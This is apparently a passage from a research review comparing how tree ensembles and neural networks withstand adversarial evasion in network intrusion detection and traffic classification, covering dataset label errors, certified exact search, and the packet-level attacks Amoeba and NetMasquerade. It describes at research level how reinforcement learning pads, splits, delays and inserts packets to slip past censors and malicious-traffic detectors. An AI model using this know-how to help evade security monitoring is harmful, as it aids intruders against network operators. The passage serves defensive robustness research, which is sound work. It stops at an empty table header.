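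Other studies make it plausible that trees use identifiers in this way. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) trained small random forests on one feature at a time, using ten older intrusion datasets with equal numbers of benign and attack flows. On CIC-IDS2017, the destination port alone gave an accuracy of 91.8%. Time features alone gave about 70% on one dataset and 85% or more on the others that had them, because the forests learned when the experimenters had run their attacks. D'hooge and colleagues recommend removing all such features before training.

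In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) compared tree-based models with a neural network on 3.6 million flows from another dataset. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for benign and attack traffic. With only behavioral features, a random forest, a boosted ensemble and a neural network all scored between 92.55% and 92.59%. Adding timestamps raised the forest to 97.37% and the boosted ensemble to 99.28%, but lowered the neural network to 84.07%. Roy and Minu explain that trees can first use time to isolate the period of an attack, then separate the flows within it by their behavior.

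This could explain why Raj and colleagues' forest was both the most accurate model on clean data and the most fragile. However, the difference between trees and networks is less consistent than the averages suggest. The neural network's average fell mainly because its detection of denial-of-service attacks varied so much across three training runs (an average of 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 47.6 points). On ARP spoofing, another attack, the network gained more from timestamps than the random forest did. Roy and Minu also didn't test any evasion attacks, so the link from time gates to fragility is an inference.

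Besides the identifiers, some behavioral features may also contribute to the collapse, because a few enormous values inflate their standard deviations. Suppose one flow in a hundred has a rate of a million packets per second, because its two packets arrived two microseconds apart, and all the others have a rate of 10. The standard deviation is then about 100,000, and a hundredth of it is 1,000 packets per second, or a hundred times the rate of an ordinary flow. FGSM can add or subtract that amount, and subtracting it would make an ordinary flow's rate negative. Retraining the forest without the five identifiers and repeating the attack would show how much of the collapse they cause.

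A real attacker also couldn't make all these changes together. They could choose a new source port or wait 21 minutes, but they couldn't make a flow's rate negative. Raj and colleagues first argue that small budgets correspond to plausible changes in packet timing and size, but later concede that their attacks produce "broken network packet samples". The experiment therefore shows that the forest is brittle in feature space, but not whether an intruder could exploit this.

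The timestamp is also a problem for the advice on deployment. If the recordings are spread evenly over five days, the standard deviation is about 1.4 days. A month later, even without an attacker, every timestamp would be about 21 standard deviations higher, a shift more than 2,000 times the smallest budget. The CNN also takes the timestamp as input, so its 95.5% accuracy is weak evidence of how it would perform on next month's traffic.

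Even the models' accuracy on unaltered flows is probably overstated. Raj and colleagues assigned individual flows to the training and test sets at random, so flows from one attack session could end up in both. Roy and Minu found that their boosted ensemble caught up to 14 percentage points more of the attacks when they split the data this way than when they held out whole recordings. The identifier problem may also help explain why Zaro's forest, on a different dataset, withstood much larger changes.

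### An earlier comparison without identifiers

Identifiers can't explain every result that favors neural networks. *Evaluating Resilience of Encrypted Traffic Classification against Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Maarouf, Sattar and Matrawy, 2021) used only five features: a flow's duration, and the mean and maximum gaps between packets in each direction. Its classifiers identified the type of encrypted traffic rather than detecting attacks. One dataset, ISCX VPN-NonVPN, has 14 classes, such as chat and streaming with or without a VPN, and the other, NIMS, has six kinds of traffic sent over SSH.

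They compared three neural networks (fully connected, convolutional and recurrent) with a single C4.5 decision tree and a k-nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a flow by the most similar flows in its training data. Besides PGD, they used zeroth-order optimization (ZOO) and DeepFool. ZOO estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the model's output changes. DeepFool approximates the boundary between classes as flat, steps towards it, and repeats until the label changes.

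On average, the neural networks withstood ZOO and PGD better than the two simpler models on both datasets, but the simpler models withstood DeepFool better on NIMS. When Maarouf and colleagues split the ISCX data into VPN and non-VPN traffic and trained separate models on each part, the simpler models did better against all three attacks. The researchers attribute this to the neural networks' need for more data, since each part had only 7,000 to 8,000 training flows.

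These results are hard to compare with those of Raj and colleagues. Maarouf and colleagues plot F1 scores as bar charts without giving the numbers, and they don't state a perturbation budget. They describe all their attacks as white-box, but PGD and DeepFool need a gradient, and they don't explain how they got one for the tree. They also tested no tree ensembles, so their study is only weak evidence for choosing a neural network over a random forest.

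## Tree ensembles that held under exact search: intrusion detection on CIC-IDS2017

The output of Zaro's tree ensembles barely changed when an attacker doubled or quintupled typical features of a flow, and an exact search like that of Kantchelian and colleagues found almost no evasions. Zaro had originally planned to use altered attacks as a stand-in for new ones, and left some attack families out of training only to check that the stand-in was realistic. The stand-in was unrealistic, because detectors that caught the altered attacks often missed the families left out of training.

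### Repairing the data

CIC-IDS2017 holds 40 hours of staged traffic from five days, according to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025). Many researchers used its labels without checking them until Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the raw packets in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*. The software that assembled the flows had closed each connection at the first FIN packet, which only means that one side has finished sending. It recorded the remaining packets as separate flows, which made up 25.9% of the dataset. The labels relied only on addresses and times, so a connection from the attacker's machine counted as an attack even if it never carried any data. A random forest trained on the faulty data learned to recognize botnet traffic partly by its reset packets, which actually indicated failed connections.

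Zaro used a later release of the dataset, from Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, corrected further errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Zaro then removed the flow IDs, addresses, ports and timestamps. Engelen and colleagues had recommended dropping all of these except perhaps the destination port, because a detector may otherwise learn to associate a particular time or machine with an attack.

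Without identifiers, many flows are exact copies of one another. Zaro removed 384,746 duplicates and 28 flows with conflicting labels, which left 1,715,197. Port scan flows shrank the most, from 159,023 in Engelen and colleagues' version to 7,695 in Zaro's, probably because the flows in a scan differ in little except the port.

Zaro trained four detectors to separate attacks from benign traffic:

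- A random forest of 100 trees.
- An XGBoost ensemble of 300 trees, up to 8 levels deep.
- A "1D-CNN", a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers.
- A small FT-Transformer, a neural network that turns each feature into a token and learns which tokens to combine.

Zaro repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which changed the sampled flows and the models' starting points. At a false-positive rate of 1%, every detector caught at least 99.9% of the unaltered attacks.

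### What the attacker may change

The detectors use 82 features, and the attacker may alter 42 of them. Under Zaro's rule, attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the protocol software frames the exchange. The 42 features cover the size, number and timing of forward packets, the flow's duration, its idle periods, and several averages and rates over both directions. The 40 fixed features include all the statistics on the victim's replies, the counts of TCP flags, the protocol, and the initial window sizes (how much data each side is initially ready to receive).

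Some of these choices make the attacker too strong, because a real attacker can't freely set an average over both directions that depends partly on the victim. Others make the attacker too weak, since attackers can configure their own machine's initial window, and any extra packets they send carry flags that raise the counts. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) lists several flag counts among the features that published packet-level attacks may disturb. Zaro's results therefore don't cover every change a real attacker could make.

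The budget applies on a logarithmic scale. If σ is a feature's standard deviation on that scale, a budget of ε lets the attacker multiply or divide 1 + |x| by up to e^(εσ). For the median alterable feature, this factor is 1.9 at a budget of 0.2 and 5.0 at 0.5. The attacker could therefore change a value of 1,000 to anything between about 525 and 1,900 at the smaller budget, or between 200 and 5,000 at the larger one. The factor is larger for features that vary more, and for a quarter of the alterable features it is at least 13 at a budget of 0.5. The attacker can change all 42 features at once. Zaro considers 0.2 plausible for a real attacker and treats 0.5 as a stress test.

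After each change, Zaro's code clips the values to the range in the training data, rounds counts to whole numbers, and puts each minimum, mean and maximum back in order.

### Searching for an evasion

Zaro computed FGSM and PGD attacks on a separate neural network and sent the altered flows to all four detectors. Zaro also ran white-box PGD on the two neural detectors, using their own gradients. As a control, Zaro moved every alterable feature by the full budget in a random direction.

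SimBA, a black-box attack, needs only the detector's score. It goes through the 42 features in random order, tries raising and lowering each by the full budget, and keeps any change that lowers the score. Because it always takes the full step, it can miss a smaller change that would evade the detector. For example, if a tree passes only flows with a mean packet size between 580 and 700 bytes, an attack that jumps from 536 to 1,000 bytes misses that range.

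Zaro therefore added a tree-aware search, which reads the thresholds from the ensemble. For each feature, it tries values just above and just below each threshold within the budget, as well as both ends of the allowed range. If more than 24 thresholds fall within the budget, it tries a random 24 of them.

Both searches change one feature at a time, so they can miss an evasion that needs two changes at once. The exact program considers every combination. Kantchelian and colleagues had used it to find the smallest successful change, but Zaro used it only to check whether any allowed change would bring a flow's score below the alarm threshold. If the solver proves that none would, the flow is certified. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, likewise define robustness as the share of test inputs that a verifier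 proves safe.

The table shows the percentage of attack flows that each detector caught. For the exact search, it gives the percentage that Zaro certified.

| Attack | Budget | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Random directions | 0.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| FGSM, transferred | 0.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 78.9 | 97.3 |
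| PGD, transferred | 0.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 75.8 | 97.4 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.2 | – | – | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.5 | – | – | 22.0 | 82.4 |
| SimBA | 0.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| SimBA | 0.5 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 18.7 | 66.7 |
| Tree-aware search | 0.2 | 99.7 | 99.7 | – | – |
| Tree-aware search | 0.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | – | – |
| Exact search, at least | 0.2 | 99.8 | 100.0 | – | – |
| Exact search, at least | 0.5 | 98.8 | 99.3 | – | – |

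The exact search covered up to 200 flows per family for each seed, for a total of roughly 20,600 searches across both ensembles and both budgets. It found 55 real evasions. Another 49 flows remained undecided because the solver ran out of time or returned a change that didn't fool the actual model. The table counts these undecided flows as failures of the ensembles. If all of them were safe, the figures at 0.5 would rise to 99.3% for the forest and 99.7% for XGBoost.

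At a budget of 0.2, the tree-aware search cut XGBoost's detection to 99.7%, although the exact program certified 100.0% after rounding. A search can't find an evasion that a correct proof rules out, so the two methods must have treated some flows or constraints differently. Zaro doesn't explain the discrepancy, which involves only about three flows in a thousand.

In the digit experiment, the weaker attack on the neural network may have exaggerated its lead over the trees. Here, weak attacks can't explain the trees' lead at a budget of 0.5. The trees' figures are certified lower bounds, so a better attack could lower only the neural networks' figures, which would widen the lead. The lead could still depend on the particular networks, which were small and trained for only ten passes through the data.

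The SimBA and white-box PGD rows use different flows, which may explain why SimBA looks stronger despite having less information. PGD was run on all 14,642 attack flows in the test set for each seed, while SimBA was run on at most 500 per family. That cap gave much more weight to botnet traffic and web attacks, where the neural networks were weakest. The 1D-CNN's detection under SimBA at 0.5 also ranged from 7.1% to 31.5% across the seeds.

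### Flows that no packets could produce

Zaro's attacks edit the feature table, and the features depend on one another. A flow's bytes per second must equal its total bytes divided by its duration, but an attack can raise all three. Zaro checked eight such identities. All the unaltered flows satisfied them. Most of the altered flows broke at least one, even at a budget of 0.05, and the share ranged from 74% to 93% depending on the attack and the budget.

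Zaro therefore reran most of the attacks, recomputing the dependent features after every step, and the results hardly changed. Under SimBA at 0.5, detection was 99.7% for the forest, 99.4% for XGBoost, 20.7% for the 1D-CNN and 65.6% for the FT-Transformer. So the networks' failures don't depend on arithmetic errors in the altered flows. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), another study of security classifiers, did not restrict its attacker to valid traffic and lists this among its limitations.

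Even a repaired flow may be impossible to send, because satisfying the identities doesn't guarantee that some sequence of packets would produce its totals. A packet-level test by elShehaby and Matrawy gives some support to Zaro's results. They added a little random padding to the packets of real malware traffic, without using any knowledge of the detectors. This never fooled their random forest, but it fooled their convolutional network on 38.4% of the UDP flows. The support is limited, because the padding also never fooled their plain neural network, and a blind attack with small changes is a mild test.

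### Why did the trees hold?

Zaro had not expected the trees to be so robust. Zaro suggests the reason is that many of their splits use the victim's replies and the TCP flags, but has not tested this.

Other studies of the same dataset make this plausible. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms in Network-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2022) ranked 78 features by their importance to a random forest, and variation in backward packet size came first. In *A Flow is a Stream of Packets* (2024), the reset flag accounted for 44% of the total importance in a boosted ensemble that detected floods from packet-level features. However, these rankings measure how much a feature helps with unaltered traffic, not whether it prevents evasion.

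elShehaby and Matrawy provide closer evidence. They scored each feature by how easily an attacker could alter it in real traffic without breaking the connection or the attack. On the improved CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 38 of 88 features scored zero. A random forest limited to features from this group had an F1 score of 0.9998, compared with 0.9999 for a forest with all the features. Trees can therefore detect these attacks without any feature that is easy to alter. But the group included the region of the destination address and the application suggested by the port, both of which Zaro had removed. It also doesn't follow that a forest with access to all the features would rely on the hard ones.

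The neural networks had the same 40 fixed features but benefited less from them, so the fixed features alone don't explain why the trees held up better. The veto from the padding example may be part of the reason, since a tree can flag a flow based on the server's replies alone, while in a network other features may outweigh those replies.

The alarm threshold may matter as well. A forest that separates known attacks almost perfectly gives most harmless flows a score near zero, so the threshold that flags 1% of them is probably low. To score below it, the attacker has to make nearly every tree classify the attack as harmless. With a threshold of one half, half the trees would be enough.

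A direct test of Zaro's explanation would be to retrain both ensembles on only the 42 alterable features and repeat the exact search. If Zaro is right, certified detection should fall sharply. Using fewer features could itself weaken the ensembles, so the test also needs comparison ensembles trained on 42 features drawn from both the alterable and the fixed ones. The two sets of ensembles would have to detect unaltered attacks about equally well. If certified detection stayed high without any fixed features, Zaro's explanation would be wrong, and the next step would be to repeat the search with a threshold of one half.

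Operators also need to know which of the fixed features are really beyond an attacker's control. Trees that rely on the size of the server's replies are hard to evade, but if they rely on the initial window of the attacker's own machine, the attacker may be able to evade them by changing a setting.

### Attack families missing from the training data

To test detection of new attacks, Zaro retrained every detector on five of the six attack families, reset the alarm threshold, and measured how much of the family left out each detector caught. The table gives the average percentage caught over five seeds.

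| Family left out | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Distributed DoS | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scan | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attack | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| **Mean** | **76.2** | **40.2** | **25.8** | **22.8** |

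All four detectors are much worse at this than at detecting altered versions of known attacks. For each model, Zaro compared the mean in this table with the lowest detection rate under any attack at budgets up to 0.2. The gap was 23.5 percentage points for the random forest, 59.5 for XGBoost, 65.0 for the 1D-CNN and 71.8 for the FT-Transformer. The gap was positive for every model and every seed.

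Robustness was also a poor basis for choosing a detector. The two tree ensembles were about equally robust, but the forest caught nearly twice as much of the traffic from unseen families as XGBoost did. The FT-Transformer was more robust than the 1D-CNN but slightly worse on unseen families. The trees were both more robust than the networks and better on unseen families, but four models are too few to establish a general relationship.

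An altered attack stays close to a known one, but a new family of attacks may lie in a completely different part of the feature space. If Zaro's explanation for the trees is right, the features that protect them may even contribute to the difficulty of detecting new families. The size of a server's replies to wrong passwords can identify password guessing however the attacker pads the packets, but it doesn't help identify a port scan.

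Some of the averaged results varied widely between seeds. The forest caught over 80% of unseen port scans with two seeds and under 26% with the other three, so the result depended heavily on which flows were in the training sample. The botnet and web-attack rows are based on only 221 and 32 test flows per seed, and Zaro draws no conclusions from either row individually. Without those two families, the gap is still 24 to 66 points.

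Detectors designed for unfamiliar traffic didn't solve the problem. Zaro trained two on benign traffic alone, so every attack was new to them. An isolation forest, which scores flows by how easily random splits separate them from the rest, caught an average of 10.5% of attacks. An autoencoder, a neural network that flags flows it can't reconstruct well, caught 4.6%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector flags an attack only if it looks stranger than 99% of harmless flows, and many harmless flows are strange too.

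The same thing makes averages over all thresholds misleading. XGBoost's AUROC on unseen port scans was 0.949, which means a random scan scored higher than a random harmless flow about 95% of the time. At the threshold actually used, XGBoost caught only 10% of the scans.

Researchers often call this "zero-day" detection, as Zaro does. But *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) points out that NIST, the US standards agency, defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits an unknown vulnerability, and that such an attack's traffic may look ordinary. Port scans and password guessing don't need an unknown vulnerability. Zaro's test measures how well models detect unfamiliar kinds of traffic, so even the forest's 76.2% is not an estimate of how many true zero-day attacks it would catch.

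Zaro did not test whether training against evasion would narrow the gap. *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it might if the training examples cover more than small changes to known attacks. Flood and colleagues wrote rules for whole regions of traffic, such as the packet sizes and rapid repetition typical of a scan, and trained small neural networks on cases that broke the rules. They report that this made the networks provably robust in some regions and improved generalization by 40% over a comparable model.

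The evidence on whether training on altered attacks makes tree ensembles more robust is mixed. Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection*, found that it did for several kinds, without a serious increase in false alarms. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani found the opposite when they formally verified tree-based models before and after such training. A model may learn to resist the altered examples that one method generates while becoming easier to evade in other ways, which only verification would reveal.

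### A second dataset and the remaining limits

Zaro repeated the experiment on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with three seeds and without the FT-Transformer. At budgets up to 0.2, the lowest detection rate was 99.8% for the random forest, 99.1% for XGBoost and 96.3% for the 1D-CNN. Mean detection of unseen families was 83.3%, 71.0% and 28.5%, respectively. XGBoost did much better than before, largely because it caught nearly all of the unseen password guessing and botnet traffic. It still missed most port scans and web attacks.

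This second result is not fully independent of the first, because the same institute staged both datasets with similar scenarios. Zaro also did not run the exact search on the second dataset, so the evidence for the trees' robustness there comes from FGSM, PGD and SimBA.

As on ACI-IoT-2023, randomly splitting flows between training and test sets makes the task easier. Zaro therefore trained on the earliest 70% of flows in each family and tested on the rest. The trees still caught at least 98.2% of the altered attacks at budgets up to 0.2, but the share caught by the 1D-CNN fell from 90.9% to 80.3%. The false-positive rate rose from 1% to about 1.5%, so the alarm threshold had begun to lose its calibration within five days of recordings.

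Correcting the labels doesn't fix flaws in the original attacks. In Engelen and colleagues' version of the dataset, 92% of the denial-of-service flows come from a tool called Hulk, which was supposed to keep connections open but sent requests to close them. A high detection rate for denial of service therefore mostly measures how well a classifier recognizes one faulty tool. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) adds that even the patched CICFlowMeter lacks the standard limit on a flow's maximum age, so an operator's own software may produce different flows from the same packets.

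Zaro's black-box attacker also sees the detector's exact score and can query it without limit. Deployed intrusion detectors usually reveal much less, so SimBA's success against the neural networks may overstate what an outsider could achieve.

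## Attacks that learn from being blocked: Amoeba and NetMasquerade

An outsider can usually see only whether a connection got through, not the detector's score. Amoeba and NetMasquerade are attacks that learn from that alone. They change packets instead of editing a table of features, and both evaded tree ensembles more than 90% of the time on average. Zaro's trees caught over 99% of altered attacks. Both results could be right, because a small change to the packets can change the features far more than Zaro's tests allowed.

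### From features back to packets

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space of real objects, such as programs or network flows, from the feature space of the lists of numbers that classifiers take as input. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z). For traffic, φ is the software that computes a flow's statistics.

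A feature-space attack finds a change δ that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ. To use it, the attacker needs a real flow z′ whose features are x + δ. Pierazzi and colleagues call finding this flow the inverse feature-mapping problem, and it is hard because φ usually can't be inverted. Many different flows can have the same statistics, and some combinations of statistics don't belong to any flow.

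Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, give the example of an attacker who can add packets to a flow but not remove any. If the features include the flow's duration and its packets per second, the altered values may each look reasonable. But multiplying them gives the number of packets, and if that is lower than in the original flow, the attacker can't produce it. Such cases are common. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, found that up to 80.3% of the altered inputs from existing attack methods were invalid as network traffic.

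Even a valid change rarely affects only one feature. Suppose a client sends four packets of 536 bytes, and the attacker wants to lower their mean size to 450. The attacker can't shrink the packets because they carry data, but can reach that mean by inserting a fifth packet of 106 bytes. This also raises the total from 2,144 to 2,250 bytes and the standard deviation from 0 to 172, and lowers the minimum packet size from 536 bytes to 106.

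Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, written η, so the attacker ends up at x + δ + η instead of x + δ. Side effects can help or hurt the attacker. If a tree flags flows whose smallest packet is under 200 bytes, inserting the packet gets the flow flagged. An attacker who knows the features can recompute them before sending anything, but one who doesn't has to find out by trying.

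Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint that an attack on real objects has to satisfy:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker is able to make. A client can pad or delay its own packets, but it can't directly rewrite the server's replies.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does its job. A password guess still has to reach the server.
- Plausibility means that the object looks normal to a person who inspects it.
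- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives any automatic cleaning before classification. If a firewall discards malformed packets, for example, an attacker can't use them as a disguise.

They also prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under constraints that are at least as loose. A certificate from an exact search therefore also covers real traffic that stays within the budget and doesn't change the fixed features. But a real attacker doesn't have to meet either condition. In the example, one small packet cut the minimum size by a factor of five, which is already the limit for a typical feature in Zaro's stress test.

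Conversely, a feature-space attack guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can set every feature to any value the constraints allow, as with the pixels of an image. Otherwise the attacker has to search among real objects. One way is to try changes and learn from the results which ones help. Pierazzi and colleagues call this a problem-driven search, and both Amoeba and NetMasquerade use it.

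### How Amoeba reshapes a connection

The attacker in the Amoeba study tries to get past an internet censor without knowing which features or what kind of model the censor uses. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls machines on both sides of the censor's gateway, so the receiving machine can remove padding and reassemble split packets.

Amoeba must deliver all the original data in order, and it can delay packets but never send them early. If the original packet has 536 bytes, Amoeba might send 300 bytes of it in one packet and the other 236 in a second packet with 164 bytes of padding. In symbols, the new packets that replace an original packet of size pᵢ must satisfy

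p̃ᵢ,₁ + p̃ᵢ,₂ + … ≥ pᵢ

Here the sum is 700 bytes, which is enough. Splitting and padding work better together than either does alone. Padding alone leaves the order of client and server packets unchanged, so it doesn't help against a classifier that uses direction. If Amoeba only split packets, the censor could add up the sizes of consecutive packets in the same direction and recover the original sizes.

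These changes have no upper limit as long as the message arrives intact. This makes sense for loading a web page, but less so for other uses. Jin and Apostolaki point out that delaying the packets of an internet call might disguise it as web browsing but would also make the call unusable. Preserving the semantics of some traffic therefore requires a limit on delay.

Amoeba instead applies a penalty that grows with the size of the change. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn higher rewards. Amoeba's action is to choose the size and delay of the next packet. The reward is higher if the censor would allow the connection so far, and lower for each byte of padding, each split and each delay. Liu and colleagues added the penalty for splits because Amoeba otherwise tended to cut packets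 into many tiny pieces.

Amoeba maximizes the total reward over the rest of the connection, so it may pad a packet heavily now to make later packets easier to disguise. It must choose each packet before it knows what comes next. Attacks that edit a completed flow avoid this problem, but they are no use to someone who has to send the first packet before receiving a reply.

### Results on Tor and V2Ray

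Liu and colleagues recorded visits to the front pages of 25,000 popular websites, with and without Tor, an anonymity network. Tor is easy to recognize because most of its packet sizes are multiples of 536 bytes. They made a second dataset with V2Ray, which hides traffic inside TLS, the encryption that secure websites use. But a browser often starts its own TLS connection inside the V2Ray tunnel, which leaves a recognizable pattern.

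The censor's classifiers and Amoeba trained on separate parts of the data. Before the attack, all six classifiers had F1 scores of at least 0.99. The table gives the percentage of connections that evaded each classifier and the percentage of the transmitted data that was padding.

| Classifier | Input | Tor: evaded | Tor: padding | V2Ray: evaded | V2Ray: padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 166 summary features | 96.5 | 39.0 | 97.2 | 40.2 |
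| Random forest | 166 summary features | 92.0 | 39.1 | 99.4 | 54.0 |
| Autoencoder-based network | Packet sequence | 89.0 | 64.8 | 93.8 | 43.2 |
| Convolutional network | Packet sequence | 87.5 | 59.0 | 96.8 | 46.1 |
| LSTM | Packet sequence | 98.2 | 58.1 | 89.2 | 7.7 |
| Support vector machine | Packet sequence | 93.0 | 44.5 | 96.4 | 51.6 |

On average, Amoeba evaded the two tree-based models about 96% of the time and the three neural networks about 92% of the time, but the order wasn't consistent. On Tor, the LSTM was the easiest model to evade, and Amoeba's success rate was six points lower against the random forest. The average gap of four points is also not much compared with the variation between training runs. When Jin and Apostolaki ran Amoeba repeatedly on other tasks, its success rate had an average standard deviation of about three points.

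Neither the trees nor the neural networks consistently took more padding to evade. On Tor, a connection needed about 0.6 bytes of padding per byte of real data to evade the trees, and about 1.5 to evade the neural networks. On V2Ray, evading the random forest took the most padding of all six models. Evading the LSTM took only 0.08 bytes per byte of data, so Amoeba had apparently found a weakness specific to that network. Delays were small, at most 10.5% of the total time.

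Knowing the model's weights would not have helped much. Liu and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a neural network's gradient to search for a small change that makes the network misclassify the flow. Although this attack had access to the weights and the completed flow, it succeeded about 92% of the time on the three neural networks, almost the same as Amoeba.

The classifiers labeled a connection by whether its score was above or below 0.5, and Liu and colleagues don't report results at a fixed false-positive rate. A stricter threshold might not have caught many more connections, at least for the neural networks, because most of the connections that evaded detection had scores close to those of ordinary traffic rather than barely past the threshold.

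Using Amoeba on a live connection would add more padding and delay. It took 0.37 milliseconds to choose each packet, longer than 67.5% of the gaps between packets in the data. Liu and colleagues suggest generating successful patterns in advance and fitting real data into them, with dummy packets when there is nothing to send. Against the random forest on Tor, this raised padding from 39.1% to 60.6% of the data, and delay from 3.7% to 38.0% of the time.

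### How many answers Amoeba needs

Amoeba normally trained for 300,000 steps, with a verdict from the classifier after each packet. The original Tor connections averaged 24.5 packets, and splitting adds more, so the training covered at most about 12,000 connections.

An attacker facing a real censor has to infer its verdicts from whether a connection still works, and the censor may judge a connection only once. Liu and colleagues therefore hid a random share of the verdicts, up to 90%, and gave Amoeba a neutral value instead. With 90% hidden, Amoeba received about 30,000 verdicts and still evaded the classifiers 79% of the time on average. Its success fell by an average of 7% against the two tree-based models and 16.5% against the other four.

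Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' inputs. The trees use features that summarize a whole connection, so a missing verdict on one packet matters little as long as the connection keeps the right overall statistics. The other models take the packets in sequence, and changing one packet can change the result.

The test was easier than evading a censor that judges only completed connections. Such a censor would give a verdict on only about 4% of packets, or one in 25, and always at the end of a connection. The test hid verdicts at random, so Amoeba still got some early feedback on many connections. The simulation also left out the consequences of failed attempts. The censor may block the server's address or port after each one, so the attacker needs a large supply of servers outside the firewall. The censor could also collect Amoeba's connections and retrain its classifier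 on them, which would force Amoeba to start again.

Network conditions had a smaller effect. When Liu and colleagues trained Amoeba on a network that lost no packets and tested it on networks that lost 2.5% to 10%, its success against the convolutional neural network fell by 6 to 8 points. Training on data with some packet loss mostly prevented this drop.

### Trees or summary features?

In the Amoeba experiment, both tree-based models used summary features and all the neural networks used packet sequences, so the experiment can't show whether trees are easier to evade than neural networks. It may show only that models using summaries are easier to evade than models using sequences. Many different packet sequences have the same mean, minimum and maximum, so an attacker has many ways to produce a harmless-looking summary. A model that takes the sequence as input can also use the order of the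 packets.

The transfer results have the same problem. Liu and colleagues tested the connections that fooled each classifier on all the others. These connections transferred well between the decision tree and the random forest, and between the autoencoder-based and convolutional networks, but less well between different kinds of model. They conclude that similar models learn similar decision boundaries. But the tree and the forest also used the same 166 features, so the shared input may partly explain the pattern. It can't fully explain it, because the V2Ray connections that fooled the LSTM did not transfer well even to the other models with the same input.

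An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training a neural network on the 166 features and a random forest on the packet sequences, then running Amoeba against both. If the neural network became as easy to evade as the trees, the features would be the cause.

### Amoeba with limits

Jin and Apostolaki limited how much Amoeba could change traffic and tested it on three tasks, which were detecting VPN traffic, identifying mobile apps and estimating the quality of video calls. One attacker controlled an endpoint and could add up to 20 packets, pad up to 20% of the existing ones, and delay the flow by up to 20% of its original duration. A second attacker controlled a router on the path and could only delay packets, up to the same limit. Amoeba's median success rate across all cases was 19.57%.

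This is far below the 94% that Liu and colleagues reported, but the tasks and datasets differed as well as the limits. The median also includes the attacker who could only delay packets, and Amoeba normally relies on changing packet sizes. In one case with the stronger attacker, Amoeba still evaded a transformer between 76% and 93% of the time, depending on the run. Even so, Amoeba's 94% depends on an attacker who can pad freely and has a cooperative machine at the other end, which someone attacking a stranger's server doesn't have.

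### NetMasquerade

NetMasquerade doesn't need the receiver's help. Liu, Zhao and colleagues designed it for attackers who send harmful traffic through a detector that drops whatever it flags (*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, 2025). "Hard-label" means the attacker learns only the detector's verdict, not its score. To get a verdict, the attacker sends a probe with the same packet sizes and timing as the planned attack but without the harmful content. If the target replies, the probe got through.

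The attack has two parts. The first is Traffic-BERT, a neural network that learns what harmless traffic looks like. Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained it on more than a million flows from a public recording of internet traffic. They hid some of the packet sizes and delays in each flow, and Traffic-BERT learned to fill them in from the rest. Training took about 75 hours and required no contact with the target.

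The second part uses reinforcement learning to decide where to change the attack flow. At each step it either changes the delay before one packet or inserts a new packet, and Traffic-BERT supplies values that would fit in harmless traffic. The original packets keep their sizes and contents. The inserted packets are built so that the victim ignores them, for example by giving them incorrect sequence numbers in a TCP flow.

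The reward depends on how many of the attack's original packets get through. Each step subtracts a fixed amount from it, and for floods, so does slowing the attack down. Unlike Amoeba, NetMasquerade has a limit of 10 changes per flow. That limit may still be loose for short flows, since 10 extra packets would completely change the statistics of a two-packet scan.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested 12 kinds of malicious traffic, including scans, floods, botnets and encrypted web attacks, against six detectors. Two detectors are tree ensembles. FlowLens is a random forest, and the researchers' version of NetBeacon uses XGBoost. Whisper mostly uses clustering. The other three are neural networks, including Kitsune, which consists of autoencoders and learns only from harmless traffic.

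They also retrained Amoeba against the same detectors, ignoring the problem that the victim would have to reassemble the packets. In five of the 72 combinations of detector and traffic, all involving fuzzing scans or spam, Amoeba produced packets with illegal sizes. The published averages count these five combinations as zero. The table's Amoeba column instead leaves out fuzzing scans and spam for every detector and averages the other ten kinds of traffic.

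| Detector | Model | Input | Evaded by NetMasquerade (%) | Evaded by Amoeba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
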